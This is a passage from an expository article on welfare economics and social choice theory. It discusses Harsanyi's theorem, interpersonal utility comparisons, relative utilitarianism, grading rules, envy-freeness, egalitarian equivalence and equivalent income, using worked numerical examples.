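Harsanyi's second argument does lead to equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming any member of society, with that person's position and preferences. An observer who maximises expected utility will then maximise the average of everyone's utilities. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) describes several difficulties. The observer must compare being Ann with 8 units to being Bob with 52, but it is unclear whose preferences this comparison would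 express, since the observer has given up their own. Observers with different attitudes to risk may also reach different rankings, and the argument provides no way to tell which is right.

The 1955 theorem also works badly when people disagree about probabilities. Ann may support a reform because she is sure it will bring jobs to her town, while Bob supports it because he is sure the jobs will go to his. They agree on the policy only because at least one of them is wrong, so it is less clear that society should follow their unanimous preference. Mongin and Pivato consider it a serious limitation that the theorem does not extend to such cases, since people do not agree on the probabilities of most policies' outcomes.

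### Diamond's fairness objection

The economist Peter Diamond criticized Harsanyi's second premise in 1967. D'Aspremont and Gevers discuss an extended version of Diamond's example, in which two people with equal claims may each receive one unit of utility, depending on the toss of a fair coin.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Decree | Ann gets a unit | Ann gets a unit |
| Lottery | Ann gets a unit | Bob gets a unit |
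| Shared fate | Both get a unit | Nobody gets a unit |

With equal weights, the expected total is one unit under every policy, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Diamond thought the lottery was better than the decree because it gives Bob a fair chance. The axioms rule out this preference because, if society does not care whether Ann or Bob gets the unit, replacing Ann with Bob when the coin lands tails cannot make a difference.

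Many people would also rank the shared fate above the lottery, because it never leaves one person ahead of the other. It is hard to justify both judgements with one method. A rule that penalises unequal outcomes after the toss ranks the shared fate above the lottery but ranks the lottery and the decree equally. A rule that penalises unequal prospects before the toss ranks the lottery above the decree but ranks the lottery and the shared fate equally. Averaging the two rules gives the intuitive ranking but makes the theory more complicated.

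A defender of Harsanyi could say that "Ann wins a fair toss" and "Ann gets the unit by decree" are different outcomes. Society could then value the first more highly without breaking any axiom. This seems reasonable if unfair treatment is bad for Bob in itself. If it isn't, the extra value of the fair toss isn't part of anyone's utility, so adding up people's utilities would leave it out.

### Does the sum measure welfare?

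Sen objected that the numbers in Harsanyi's theorem represent choices between lotteries and need not measure how well off anyone is. *Lessons from economics* traces similar mistakes to the word "utility", which can mean either a person's well-being or a number that represents their preferences.

The difference can change the ranking of policies. Suppose Ann and Bob choose between gambles as if utility were the logarithm of consumption, but their well-being is really the square root of consumption. Total well-being is then 10.04 under the trade reform, 9.49 under the status quo and 9.47 under the transfer reform. A utilitarian who adds up well-being would choose the trade reform, but the equally weighted sum of Harsanyi's utilities is highest under the transfer reform.

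Weymark added that the sum is partly a matter of notation. The logarithm is convenient because its expected value represents people's choices under risk, but consumption ranks riskless states in the same order. An analyst who used consumption as the utility number would write the same social ranking as a product rather than a sum.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a formal reply. They imagine an observer who already ranks riskless states by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. If people's utilities can vary enough, the well-being numbers must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities too. The ranking of an observer who added square roots in the example could not be extended this way. By Harsanyi's theorem, it would also have to follow a weighted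 sum of logarithms, and no such sum agrees with the square roots about every division of the good.

This makes the objection more precise, but the observer can still keep the square roots. An observer who thinks people are too cautious for their own good can reject the third premise and overrule even unanimous preferences about lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin also acknowledge that their result gives weighted sums, so it does not show that everyone should count equally.

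Greaves instead argues, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, that early utilitarians used words such as "happiness" without settling what makes one gain twice as large as another, so Harsanyi could use choices under risk to make the idea precise without contradicting an established scale. This is a good defence of calling his theorem utilitarian. But if several scales are equally legitimate, the choice between logarithms and square roots is partly a decision about how to use a word, and a government's choice between the two reforms would depend on that decision.

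### Where comparisons could come from

Ann's choices under risk can show how quickly her utility rises with her consumption, but not how her gains compare with Bob's. An analyst could rescale everyone's utility to run from 0 at their worst option to 1 at their best, but this scale is a convention and doesn't measure how their gains compare, as the next section explains.

Another source is surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Suppose a policy raises Ann's answer from 4 to 6 and lowers Bob's from 8 to 7, so total reported satisfaction rises by one point. If Ann always answers two points lower than Bob would for the same quality of life, we can still use their answers to compare her gain with his loss, but not to compare their levels of well-being. If one of Bob's points represents three times as much well-being as one of Ann's, the policy lowers total well-being. Utilitarian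 sums therefore require that a point represent the same amount of well-being for everyone, while maximin requires that the same answer represent the same level of well-being.

Researchers can look for such differences by asking everyone to rate the same fictional lives. If Ann rates three lives 3, 5 and 7 while Bob rates them 4, 5 and 6, one of his points may be worth two of hers. The policy's gain and loss would then cancel out. This correction assumes that Ann and Bob agree about how good the fictional lives are. If Bob sees less difference between the lives than Ann does, researchers would mistake a difference in values for a difference in how the two use the scale.

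Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends comparisons between people with an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, which is to measure happiness in units of the smallest increase a person can perceive. If Ann's loss from the trade reform is four such steps and Bob's gain is three, the reform lowers total happiness. The unit has a clear meaning for each person, unlike a point on a survey. But treating one person's smallest step as equal to another's is a further assumption that gives more weight to people who notice finer differences. If Bob could distinguish ten times as many levels of happiness as Ann over the same range of consumption, his gains would count ten times as much, as Robbins's visitor claimed for his own caste.

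The economist Peter Hammond gave up the search for a psychological unit and based comparisons between people on the choices of an ethical observer. This observer decides what people will have and even what characteristics they will be born with. D'Aspremont and Gevers quote Hammond's view that what matters are "comparisons of the utilities of different people to the chooser", meaning the observer. If the observer would accept a loss of one unit for Bob to give Ann half a unit, then an extra unit for Ann is worth twice as much as one for Bob.

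Such comparisons are easy to interpret because they describe what somebody would choose, but using them to justify those choices is circular. An observer will assign utilities that support whichever reform they favour, trade or transfer. Robbins could have accepted such comparisons as openly ethical judgements.

But the numbers in Sen's framework do not have to describe anyone's state of mind. An analyst could apply maximin to an index of income, health and basic liberties, which outsiders can observe. It is then hard to choose how much each item counts, especially when Ann and Bob would weigh them differently. Rough comparisons may also be enough for some decisions, as the section on incomplete rankings explains. With logarithmic utilities, for example, the transfer reform beats both alternatives whenever Ann's weight is more than 0.8 times Bob's, so an observer who is sure her weight is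 above that threshold does not need an exact figure.

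## Putting utilities on a common scale without comparing people

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much Ann's utility should count relative to Bob's. Some economists settle this with a general rule for scaling utilities, so that nobody has to judge in each case who gains more.

### Relative utilitarianism

The best-known rule, relative utilitarianism, gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best option a utility of 1, then adds up everyone's utilities. Each person's choices between gambles determine the utilities in between. With logarithmic utility, Ann is indifferent between the status quo and a gamble with a 24% chance of the transfer reform and a 76% chance of the trade reform, so the status quo scores 0.24 for her. It scores 0.64 for Bob, for a total of about 0.89. Each reform totals 1 because it is best for one of them and worst for the other.

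In Harsanyi's terms, the rule sets Ann's weight at 0.80 times Bob's, the weight at which the two reforms tie. With only two options, everyone who is not indifferent gives 1 to one and 0 to the other, so the rule becomes a majority vote.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They assumed that people and society rank lotteries by expected utility. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, discuss the main conditions:

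- Anonymity: society treats people symmetrically.
- Monotonicity, in a very weak form: roughly, when somebody's preferences shift towards an option, society's do not shift away from it.
- Continuity, in a technical sense: small changes in people's preferences do not make society's preferences jump.
- Independence of redundant alternatives: an option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good for everyone. As long as it stays redundant, changes in what people think of it do not affect how society ranks the rest.

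The last condition replaces Arrow's independence condition, which stops society from responding to strength of preference. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, illustrates the difference with two people and three options. The first option is worth 1 to one person and 0 to the other, the second swaps these values, and the third is worth α to both. Arrow's condition requires the same social ranking for every α between 0 and 1. Relative utilitarianism gives the third option a total of 2α and each of the others a total of 1, so the third ranks last if α is 0.1 and first if α is 0.9.

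Börgers and Choo give a simpler derivation that starts from Harsanyi's weighted sum. They assume that the trade-off between two people depends only on those two people's preferences, so society cannot give someone extra weight for belonging to a minority. Independence of redundant alternatives then implies that a person's weight does not depend on their own preferences either, so society cannot give someone less weight for having bad taste. Anonymity makes all the weights equal. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people.

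### What equal treatment means here

Relative utilitarianism treats people equally by giving the step from worst option to best the same weight for everyone. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another by finding a change in their chance of getting their best option rather than their worst that matters equally to them. They require society to be indifferent between two options when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. Adding this condition to Harsanyi's premises gives relative utilitarianism, as long as each person's utility can vary independently of the others'.

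Karni and Weymark call their measure a normative judgement. It treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not", an assumption Robbins allowed as an ethical principle. The measure thus still compares people, but in the same way in every case.

Putting utilities on a common scale can compare people poorly. In an example from *Rational Bargaining* (2026), one person values an item at $100 and another values it at $50. If the analyst rescales their utilities, the case looks the same as one in which both value it at $50. Willingness to pay is biased towards the rich, but rescaling would discard the difference between the two valuations even if it reflected a difference in need. Rescaling also gives someone who barely cares which policy the government chooses as much weight as someone whose livelihood depends on it.

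### Dependence on the list of options

Suppose Ann's utility is 1 for option x and 0 for option y, and Bob's is the reverse, so x and y tie with a total of 1 each. Then a third option, z, is added, worth 0.5 to Ann and −9 to Bob. Bob's utilities now run from −9 to 1, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 raises his utility for x from 0 to 0.9. The total for x is now 1.9, while the total for y is still 1, so adding z has broken the tie.

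| Option | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Adding z breaks the tie in favour of x, even though nobody would choose z, since both people prefer x to it. Because z is terrible for Bob, it stretches his scale, so his preference for y over x counts for less. Arrow considered this method in 1951 and called it "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason, as Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency*.

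The same thing happens with the three policies. The table gives their totals when the analyst adds a fourth policy that is clearly worse than one already on the list.

| Policy added | Status quo | Trade reform | Transfer reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 40) | 1.14 | 1.34 | 1 |
| (20, 10) | 1.08 | 1 | 1.56 |

An analyst could make either reform win by choosing which bad policy to add.

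Dhillon and Mertens fix the set of options in advance and make it broad enough to include the best and worst that could happen to each person, so that nobody can change the result by adding an option later. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show that the choice between a narrow set and a broad one depends on which of two conditions an analyst relaxes. The scale covers only the available options if society may ignore preferences about unavailable ones, and it covers everything possible if removing an available option must never change how society ranks the others.

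Peitler and Schlag use an example from Pearce to argue that unavailable options can matter because they show how much is at stake. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth child dies. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured of a fatal illness. If these are the only options, x wins by four to one. If we add four unavailable options, in each of which a different one of the first four children dies, the extra toy becomes a tiny part of each of those children's scales, and y wins.

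Somebody still has to decide which policies count as possible. If the set includes every policy that gives Ann and Bob between 1 and 59 units each, and both have logarithmic utility, their utilities span the same range. The rule then ranks policies by the sum of the logarithms, which favours the transfer reform. If the set allowed Ann to fall much lower than Bob, her utility would get less weight, and the rule could favour the trade reform.

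In some settings the limits are fairly natural. Peitler and Schlag consider a monopolist who has no production costs and charges students $20 and adults $35. If the government bans separate prices, everyone pays $30. Consumer surplus, the value buyers place on their purchases minus what they pay, falls from $10,000 to $2,500 for students and rises from $61,250 to $80,000 for adults. Total surplus rises, so the ban passes the usual test.

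Peitler and Schlag instead scale each group's surplus from 0, when nobody buys, to 1, when the product is free. The ban lowers the students' score from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to 0.33. It fails this test if the groups are the same size, but passes if students make up less than about 29% of the population.

### A numerical measure of inefficiency

Gonczarowski and Segev remove part of the dependence on the list by ignoring dominated options such as z, those for which another available option is better for somebody and worse for nobody. They also want to measure how inefficient an option is, and to compare these measurements across different societies and sets of options.

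Their method starts with a finite set of options and people who rank lotteries over them by expected utility. It gives each option or lottery an inefficiency score of zero or more, which must satisfy six axioms:

- Pareto monotonicity: a dominated option has a higher score than any option that dominates it.
- Anonymity: exchanging people's preferences changes no score.
- Expected inefficiency: a lottery's score is the average of its outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities.
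- Independence: removing options does not change the difference between two remaining options' scores, provided that each person's best option and worst outcome on the Pareto frontier stay equally good for them.
- Population-size stability: if several identical groups face the same choice separately, score differences for all of them together are the same as for one group.
- Feasibility: some option has a score of zero.

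Gonczarowski and Segev prove that only one measure satisfies all six, apart from the choice of unit. Let mᵢ and Mᵢ be person i's lowest and highest utility on the Pareto frontier. Average welfare is

V(x) = (1/n) Σ (uᵢ(x) − mᵢ)/(Mᵢ − mᵢ),

and the inefficiency of x is the highest available V minus V(x). They call this the frontier-normalized loss in average welfare, or FLAW.

In the example with x, y and z, the frontier runs from x to y, so adding z changes neither scale. x and y still tie with a FLAW of zero, and z has a FLAW of 4.75.

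Among Ann and Bob's policies, the reforms have a FLAW of zero and the status quo has a FLAW of about 0.06. The status quo is efficient if the government must choose one policy for certain, but not if it can use lotteries. With logarithmic utility, Ann and Bob would both prefer a 70% chance of the trade reform and a 30% chance of the transfer reform over the status quo.

FLAW therefore gives a reason to leave the status quo but doesn't help choose between the reforms. It also still depends on undominated options that nobody is likely to choose. Suppose the government could also adopt an extreme transfer leading to (21, 10), which gives Ann one more unit than the transfer reform and Bob 15 fewer. It is on the frontier because it is Ann's favourite. Adding it stretches Bob's scale much more than Ann's, and the trade reform's FLAW rises from zero to 0.25 while the transfer reform's stays at zero.

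Gonczarowski and Segev apply FLAW to the allocation of objects such as housing or school places without money. In a common method called random serial dictatorship, people take turns in random order, each choosing their favourite remaining object. Suppose three people rank three flats in the same order, and each values the best at 1 and the worst at 0. Two of them value the middle flat at 0.1, and the third values it at 0.9. Random serial dictatorship gives everyone an equal chance of each flat. All three would do better if the third person took the middle flat and the other two tossed a coin for the best one. The FLAW of the random method is about 0.18.

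Its FLAW is at most about 0.69 in the worst case. Any other method that uses only people's rankings of the objects has a worst case of at least ½ − 1/n for n people, so none can reduce the worst case by more than about 28%. This is useful for comparing methods, but it guarantees little to the people involved, because the FLAW of an efficient allocation never exceeds 1.

FLAW measures the average loss, not who bears it. Gonczarowski and Segev consider this appropriate for a measure of efficiency and acknowledge that different axioms might produce a very different measure.

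### Grades instead of rankings

Grading is a simpler way to avoid the dependence on other options. If people grade each policy as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, adding another policy need not change the grades of the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that grades contain more information than a ranking, though they do not measure the size of a gain. For example, someone who grades one policy "good" ranks it above another whether they grade the other "acceptable" or "terrible", so the ranking omits that difference.

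Median grading ranks each option by the middle grade it receives. In the table, Ann ranks the options A, B, C; Bob ranks them B, C, A; and Carol ranks them C, A, B. These rankings would produce a cycle under majority voting.

| Option | Ann | Bob | Carol | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Terrible | Good | Good |
| B | Acceptable | Excellent | Poor | Acceptable |
| C | Terrible | Poor | Excellent | Poor |

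With an odd number of people, at least three, median grading satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they refer to grades instead of rankings:

- It accepts any list of grades.
- It always gives an ordering, because the grades themselves have an order.
- If everyone gives x a higher grade than y, the median for x is higher too.
- The ranking of x and y depends only on the grades people give those two.
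- Nobody is a dictator. If Ann grades x "good" and y "poor" while everyone else does the reverse, y ranks higher.

Median grading often produces ties. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's majority judgment breaks them by removing one median grade from each tied option and comparing the medians of the remaining grades, taking the lower of the two middle grades when the number is even. For example, if x receives excellent, good and terrible while y receives good, good and poor, both have a median of good. Removing one good from each leaves x with excellent and terrible, and y with good and poor. Since poor is better than terrible, y wins.

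All this depends on people using the grades the same way. Suppose Carol grades more severely and calls A "poor" and B "terrible", although her opinion of them hasn't changed. A's median falls to "poor", and B now ranks first. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's standards may differ widely, their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies. A shared grading language is therefore a way of comparing people, much like the comparable utility levels in the previous section.

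Arrow eventually accepted that his framework had left out this possibility. In a 2012 interview, he said that letting voters call options good or bad "changes the nature of voting". But the median has a serious drawback for judging policies that hurt some people, because a reform that two people call good and the third calls terrible beats one that all three call acceptable, however badly the third person suffers.

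### Combining choices instead of utilities

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, avoid scaling utilities. They start from the probability that each person, or a member of each group, would choose each option. These probabilities come from a random utility function in which ties have zero probability. Their planner may also choose at random.

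The main axiom applies the Pareto principle to these probabilities. If everyone would choose x at least twice as often as y from some list, the planner must do so too. More generally, for any numbers c(x) assigned to the options on the list, if the average of c is at least zero under each person's choice probabilities, it must be at least zero under the planner's.

Their main theorem shows that this axiom holds exactly when the planner's distribution of utility functions is a weighted average of everyone else's:

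π = α₁π₁ + … + αₘπₘ,

where πᵢ is the distribution for person or group i, and the weights αᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. In effect, the planner picks a person at random, with these weights as the probabilities, and lets that person choose.

Suppose 90% of one group and 30% of an equally large group prefer option a to option b. The random planner chooses a with a probability of 60%. A utilitarian who assigns everyone a utility of 0 for b, and either 1 or −1 for a depending on whether they prefer it, would choose a for certain. Tripling the second group's utilities would make the utilitarian choose b for certain, although everyone would still prefer the same option as before. The random planner would still choose a with a probability of 60%.

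With equal weights, the planner would toss a coin between Ann's favourite reform and Bob's. This gives each of them a fair chance, as Diamond wanted, but it may not be a good compromise. To Bob, an even chance of 25 or 52 units is worth only about 36 units for certain, so he would rather keep his 40. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey suggest that people could take turns when similar choices recur, but this helps less with a reform that a government will adopt only once.

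The theory also supports a statistic that a government can use without choosing policies at random. Suppose a planner weights each group by its share of the population and must choose between the old prices and the new prices minus a payment. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prove that the planner is equally likely to choose either when the payment equals the *median* compensating variation in the population. Other percentiles correspond to supermajority rules, and different weights let an analyst count some groups more heavily.

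Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey illustrate this with the limits on Japanese car exports to the United States in the 1980s. An earlier study estimated that the limits cost households that bought a car $317 on average. They reproduced the study's model and found a similar average of $319, but a median of zero to the nearest dollar. Most households lost almost nothing, which the average alone does not show. But a policy that cost one household in three $957 and the rest nothing would have the same average and median, so the median cannot replace the average either.

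The median also conflicts with Harsanyi's Pareto condition. Suppose one policy gives Ann $12 and costs Bob $2, and another does the reverse. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey define the median of two values as the lower one, so the median is −$2 for both policies. A planner who rejects each policy would presumably reject a coin toss between them, yet Ann and Bob might both welcome the toss.

A positive median means that more than half the population gains. Testing a policy by its median is therefore the same as holding a majority vote between the policy and the status quo, and it can produce Condorcet's cycles when analysts compare several policies in pairs. A policy that gave 51% of people a dollar each and took $10,000 from each of the others would also pass this test. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey acknowledge that the median gives each person's gain equal weight, whatever its size.

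## Fairness criteria built from preferences alone

Samuelson thought society could judge a distribution by what people have, without measuring anyone's satisfaction. This is simple with one good. If Ann has 10 units and Bob has 40, Bob has more. But suppose Ann has 10 apples and 2 oranges, and Bob has 3 apples and 11 oranges. Neither has more of both fruits, so an analyst needs another way to decide who is better off. Fairness criteria do this using Ann's and Bob's own ordinal preferences.

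### Envy-free allocations

An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. "Envy" here means only that preference, not resentment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* credits the first extensive analysis of this idea to the French economist Serge Kolm in 1972.

As in earlier examples, suppose Ann's utility from a apples and o oranges is a^0.75 × o^0.25, and Bob's is a^0.25 × o^0.75. Their "apple shares", the fractions of their budgets they would spend on apples, are 0.75 and 0.25. Ann gets a utility of 6.7 from her own bundle and would get 4.2 from Bob's. Bob gets 7.9 from his own bundle and would get 3.0 from Ann's. Neither prefers the other's bundle, so the allocation is envy-free. The test compares each person's utilities only with each other, so it doesn't matter how anyone's utility is scaled.

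Dividing all the fruit equally also prevents envy, but it is usually inefficient. If Ann and Bob each have 6.5 of each fruit, both would gain by swapping some of her oranges for some of his apples. A better method is to give them equal budgets and let them trade. If each has £13, both fruits will cost £1 in equilibrium, and Ann will buy 9.75 apples and 3.25 oranges, while Bob will buy 3.25 apples and 9.75 oranges. Neither envies the other, because each could have afforded the other's bundle, and the outcome is efficient by the first welfare theorem. Hal Varian showed in 1976 that in a very large population with varied enough tastes, trading from equal budgets leads to the only allocation that is both efficient and envy-free.

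A rule that favours envy-free allocations violates Arrow's independence condition. Suppose a reform would move half an apple and half an orange from Bob to Ann. However much each of them values apples relative to oranges, Ann supports the reform and Bob opposes it, because she gets more of both fruits and he gets less.

| Apple shares (Ann, Bob) | Before: (10, 2) and (3, 11) | After: (10.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 10.5) |
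|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | No envy | No envy |
| 0.55, 0.25 | Ann envies Bob | No envy |
| 0.75, 0.55 | No envy | Bob envies Ann |

The rule violates independence because it approves the reform in the second row and rejects it in the third, although each person's view of the reform is the same in both. To apply the rule, an analyst has to know what Ann and Bob think of both the reform and each other's bundles.

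Envy-freeness has serious limits as a way of ranking policies. It sorts allocations into only two classes, those with envy and those without. In the three-policy example, Ann envies Bob under every policy, even the transfer reform, where he has 25 units to her 20, so the criterion cannot rank the three. It can also conflict with weak Pareto. If everyone had one apple and one orange, nobody would envy anyone, but everyone might prefer a more plentiful allocation that involved some envy. An analyst could keep the Pareto comparison and use envy just for the cases it leaves open, but Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, cite a proof by Koichi Tadenuma that this produces cycles.

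The economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler found in 1974 that when people differ in skill, there may be no allocation that is both efficient and envy-free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to a conflict between two principles, both implied by the absence of envy. The first is that people with the same tastes should end up equally satisfied, however skilled they are. The second is that people with the same skills should not envy each other's combination of work and pay.

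### A weaker independence condition

Bengt Hansson in 1973 and Pazner in 1979 proposed a weaker condition than Arrow's. It uses indifference curves. A person's indifference curve through a bundle consists of all the bundles that the person finds exactly as good. Let Iᵢ(x) be person i's indifference curve through what they have in state x. The condition is:

If every person i has the same indifference set through x, Iᵢ(x), and the same indifference set through y, Iᵢ(y), in two preference profiles, then society ranks x against y the same way in both.

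Ranking by envy satisfies this condition, because Ann envies Bob exactly when his bundle lies above her indifference curve. With an apple share of 0.75, her curve through (10, 2) also passes through about (5.7, 11), so Bob's bundle of 3 apples and 11 oranges lies below it. With an apple share of 0.55, the curve passes through about (2.5, 11), and his bundle lies above it.

Society may therefore consider bundles that no policy offers, which Arrow wanted to exclude. But it still can't use strength of preference, and it can use only people's indifference curves through the bundles being compared. Marc Fleurbaey and others have since shown that this is enough information to rank all allocations, including inefficient ones.

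### Egalitarian equivalence

In 1978 Pazner and Schmeidler proposed egalitarian equivalence as an alternative to the absence of envy. An allocation is egalitarian-equivalent if there is a single bundle that everyone finds exactly as good as what they have. Each person is then as well off as they would be in an imaginary economy where everybody had that bundle.

To turn this idea into a ranking, an analyst chooses a reference bundle r and gives each person a score:

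sᵢ(x) = the largest number s for which person i finds their bundle in x at least as good as s × r.

The analyst then favours the allocation with the highest minimum score. Suppose the reference bundle is all the fruit in the economy, (13, 13), and the apple shares are 0.75 and 0.25.

| Allocation | Ann's score | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| After the reform | 0.56 | 0.56 |
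| Trade from equal budgets | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Before the reform, Ann finds her bundle exactly as good as 51% of all the fruit, and Bob finds his as good as 61%. Ann counts as worse off, so society should approve the reform. Trading from equal budgets is better still, because it also removes the waste.

This ranking is complete and transitive, satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator. It violates only Arrow's independence condition, and it satisfies the weaker version. Robbins's visitor could not raise his score by claiming extra satisfaction.

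With a single good, scores are proportional to consumption, so the three policies rank as they do under maximin. Baqaee and Burstein's compensated agent also depends on the lowest of several ratios, but those ratios compare people with their own past consumption. The scores here compare everyone with the same reference bundle, so they don't protect existing inequality.

Egalitarian equivalence also has an advantage over the absence of envy when an economy grows. Better technology in a market economy typically helps some people and hurts others, even if everyone could have gained. A government that kept everyone's score equal would make sure they all gained or lost together.

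The result depends on the reference bundle, however. If it is (10, 20), Ann's score before the reform is 0.56 and Bob's is 0.47. Bob loves oranges, so he values this bundle much more than his own, and he now counts as worse off than Ann. The reform would lower his score to 0.44, so society should reject it.

### Equivalent income

Applied economists more often measure well-being in money. A person's money-metric utility is the least they would have to spend, at fixed reference prices p, to be as well off as they are:

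mᵢ(x) = min {p · z : person i finds bundle z at least as good as their bundle in x}.

A broader version, equivalent income, covers things that people cannot buy, such as health. Da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income*, define it as

y* = y − WTP(z → z̄),

where y is income, z is the person's actual health, z̄ is a reference level such as perfect health, and WTP is the most the person would pay to move from z to z̄. Suppose Ann earns £30,000 and would give up £12,000 a year to be free of chronic pain, while Bob earns £25,000 and would give up £3,000 to cure a mild allergy. Their equivalent incomes are £18,000 and £22,000, so Ann is worse off despite her higher salary.

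Because the reference prices stay fixed, each allocation has one total, and ranking allocations by these totals cannot produce contradictions, as ranking them by sums of compensating variations can. But who counts as poor can depend on the choice of prices. The table uses the original allocation of fruit.

| Reference prices | Ann, with (10, 2) | Bob, with (3, 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Apples £1, oranges £1 | £11.73 | £13.95 |
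| Apples £2, oranges £1 | £19.74 | £16.59 |

Ann would need a lot of money to match her bundle if apples were expensive, so using higher apple prices makes her look richer. An analyst might avoid choosing one set of prices by using the prices each person actually faces, such as their own wage as the price of leisure. *Interpersonal comparisons by means of money metric utilities* (Capéau, Decoster and De Sadeleer, 2019) shows that this violates several common fairness principles. For example, two people with the same tastes and the same bundle could get different scores.

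### Why adding equivalent incomes can hurt the poor

Samuelson, who popularized the money metric, warned in 1974 against adding it up across people, calling the practice "an illogical perversion". Blackorby and Donaldson (1988), in *Money metric utility*, pointed out that the sum can fall when a rich person gives something to a poor one.

Suppose Ann and Bob now have the same tastes, and their utility from f units of food and g units of other goods is 20√f + g. The reference price of each good is £1 per unit. At these prices, either of them would spend a budget of less than £100 entirely on food. Ann has 25 units of food and nothing else, and Bob has 100 units of food and 100 units of other goods. Bob then gives Ann 20 units of other goods.

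| | Ann's equivalent income | Bob's equivalent income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | £25 | £200 | £225 |
| After the gift | £36 | £180 | £216 |

Ann would have been just as happy with 11 more units of food, so the gift raises her equivalent income by only £11. Bob loses £20, so the sum of their equivalent incomes falls by £9, even though he still has more of everything than Ann. A second identical gift would raise her equivalent income by £13, because equivalent income can have increasing returns. Blackorby and Donaldson proved that equivalent income avoids increasing returns at every set of reference prices only if people divide each extra pound between goods in the same proportions however rich they are. This condition is as unrealistic here as it was for sums of compensating variations. Many economists stopped using the measure.

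Schlee and Khan (2020), in *Money-Metrics in Applied Welfare Analysis*, offer a limited defence by proving that if the reference prices are the equilibrium prices of a competitive economy, the equilibrium allocation maximises the sum. That allocation may be equal or very unequal, depending on what people owned at the start, so they regard the sum as largely neutral about distribution. For example, if Ann and Bob both had apple shares of 0.5, and apples and oranges cost £1 each, the sum would be £26 whether they split the 13 apples and 13 oranges equally or Bob took them all. This neutrality makes the sum little use for judging distributions.

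### Priority for the worst-off

Because adding up the scores fails, Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2011), in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, look at the lowest score instead. They aim to rank economic situations in a way that respects each person's preferences about consumption, work and leisure and gives priority to the worse-off. They find that even a minimal aversion to inequality then requires *absolute* priority for the worst-off.

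The example shows why. If society should always approve a gift to someone with the same tastes and less of everything, it must accept a loss of £20 for Bob in return for a gain of £11 for Ann. If the tastes they share were different, a similar gift might be worth only a penny to her. A ranking based only on equivalent incomes must treat this case like any other in which Bob loses £20 and Ann gains a penny, so society would have to approve them all, which happens only under rules like maximin and leximin.

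Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe (2018), in *Who’s afraid of aggregating money metrics?*, reject the first step. Before the gift, the allocation of food and other goods was efficient. Afterwards, Ann would gladly swap some of her new goods for some of Bob's food, so the gift reduced inequality but also created waste. Bosmans and colleagues ask society to approve only transfers that leave efficiency unchanged. They combine this principle with four other conditions:

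- Exchanging the bundles of two people with the same tastes makes no difference.
- Small changes in an allocation do not make its ranking jump.
- More of every good for somebody, and no less of any good for anyone else, is an improvement.
- The ranking depends only on scores that measure people's situations against a common set of references, such as bundles or budgets.

They prove that the scores must then be equivalent incomes, and that society may choose any degree of aversion to inequality, from none to nearly absolute priority for the worst-off. This seems the better response. Anyone who cares about Ann has a reason to send her food instead, and should not have to accept enormous losses for tiny gains just because some ways of helping her are wasteful.

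### Transfers that conflict with people's preferences

So far the giver and the receiver have had the same tastes. Fleurbaey and Trannoy proved that weak Pareto conflicts with an intuitive principle for transfers between people with different tastes. Under this principle, society should approve a transfer if the giver starts with more of every good than the receiver and does not end up with less of any. The conflict arises as soon as two people have different preferences. Four allocations show it. As before, the apple shares are 0.75 for Ann and 0.25 for Bob.

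| Allocation | Ann's bundle | Bob's bundle | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (16, 5) | (20, 15) | 11.96 | 16.12 |
| 2 | (18, 10) | (18, 10) | 15.54 | 11.58 |
| 3 | (15, 20) | (5, 16) | 16.12 | 11.96 |
| 4 | (10, 18) | (10, 18) | 11.58 | 15.54 |

In allocation 1, Bob has more of both fruits. Giving Ann two apples and five oranges produces allocation 2, where their bundles are equal, so 2 is at least as good as 1. Both people prefer 3 to 2. In allocation 3, Ann has more of both fruits, and a transfer to Bob produces allocation 4, so 4 is at least as good as 3. But both people prefer 1 to 4, so the rankings form a cycle.

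In this example, the total amounts of fruit in the first two allocations differ from those in the last two. If the totals are fixed, two people are not enough to produce such a cycle, but Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that three are. Giving one principle priority and using the other only to settle the remaining cases also fails, because the same cycle appears.

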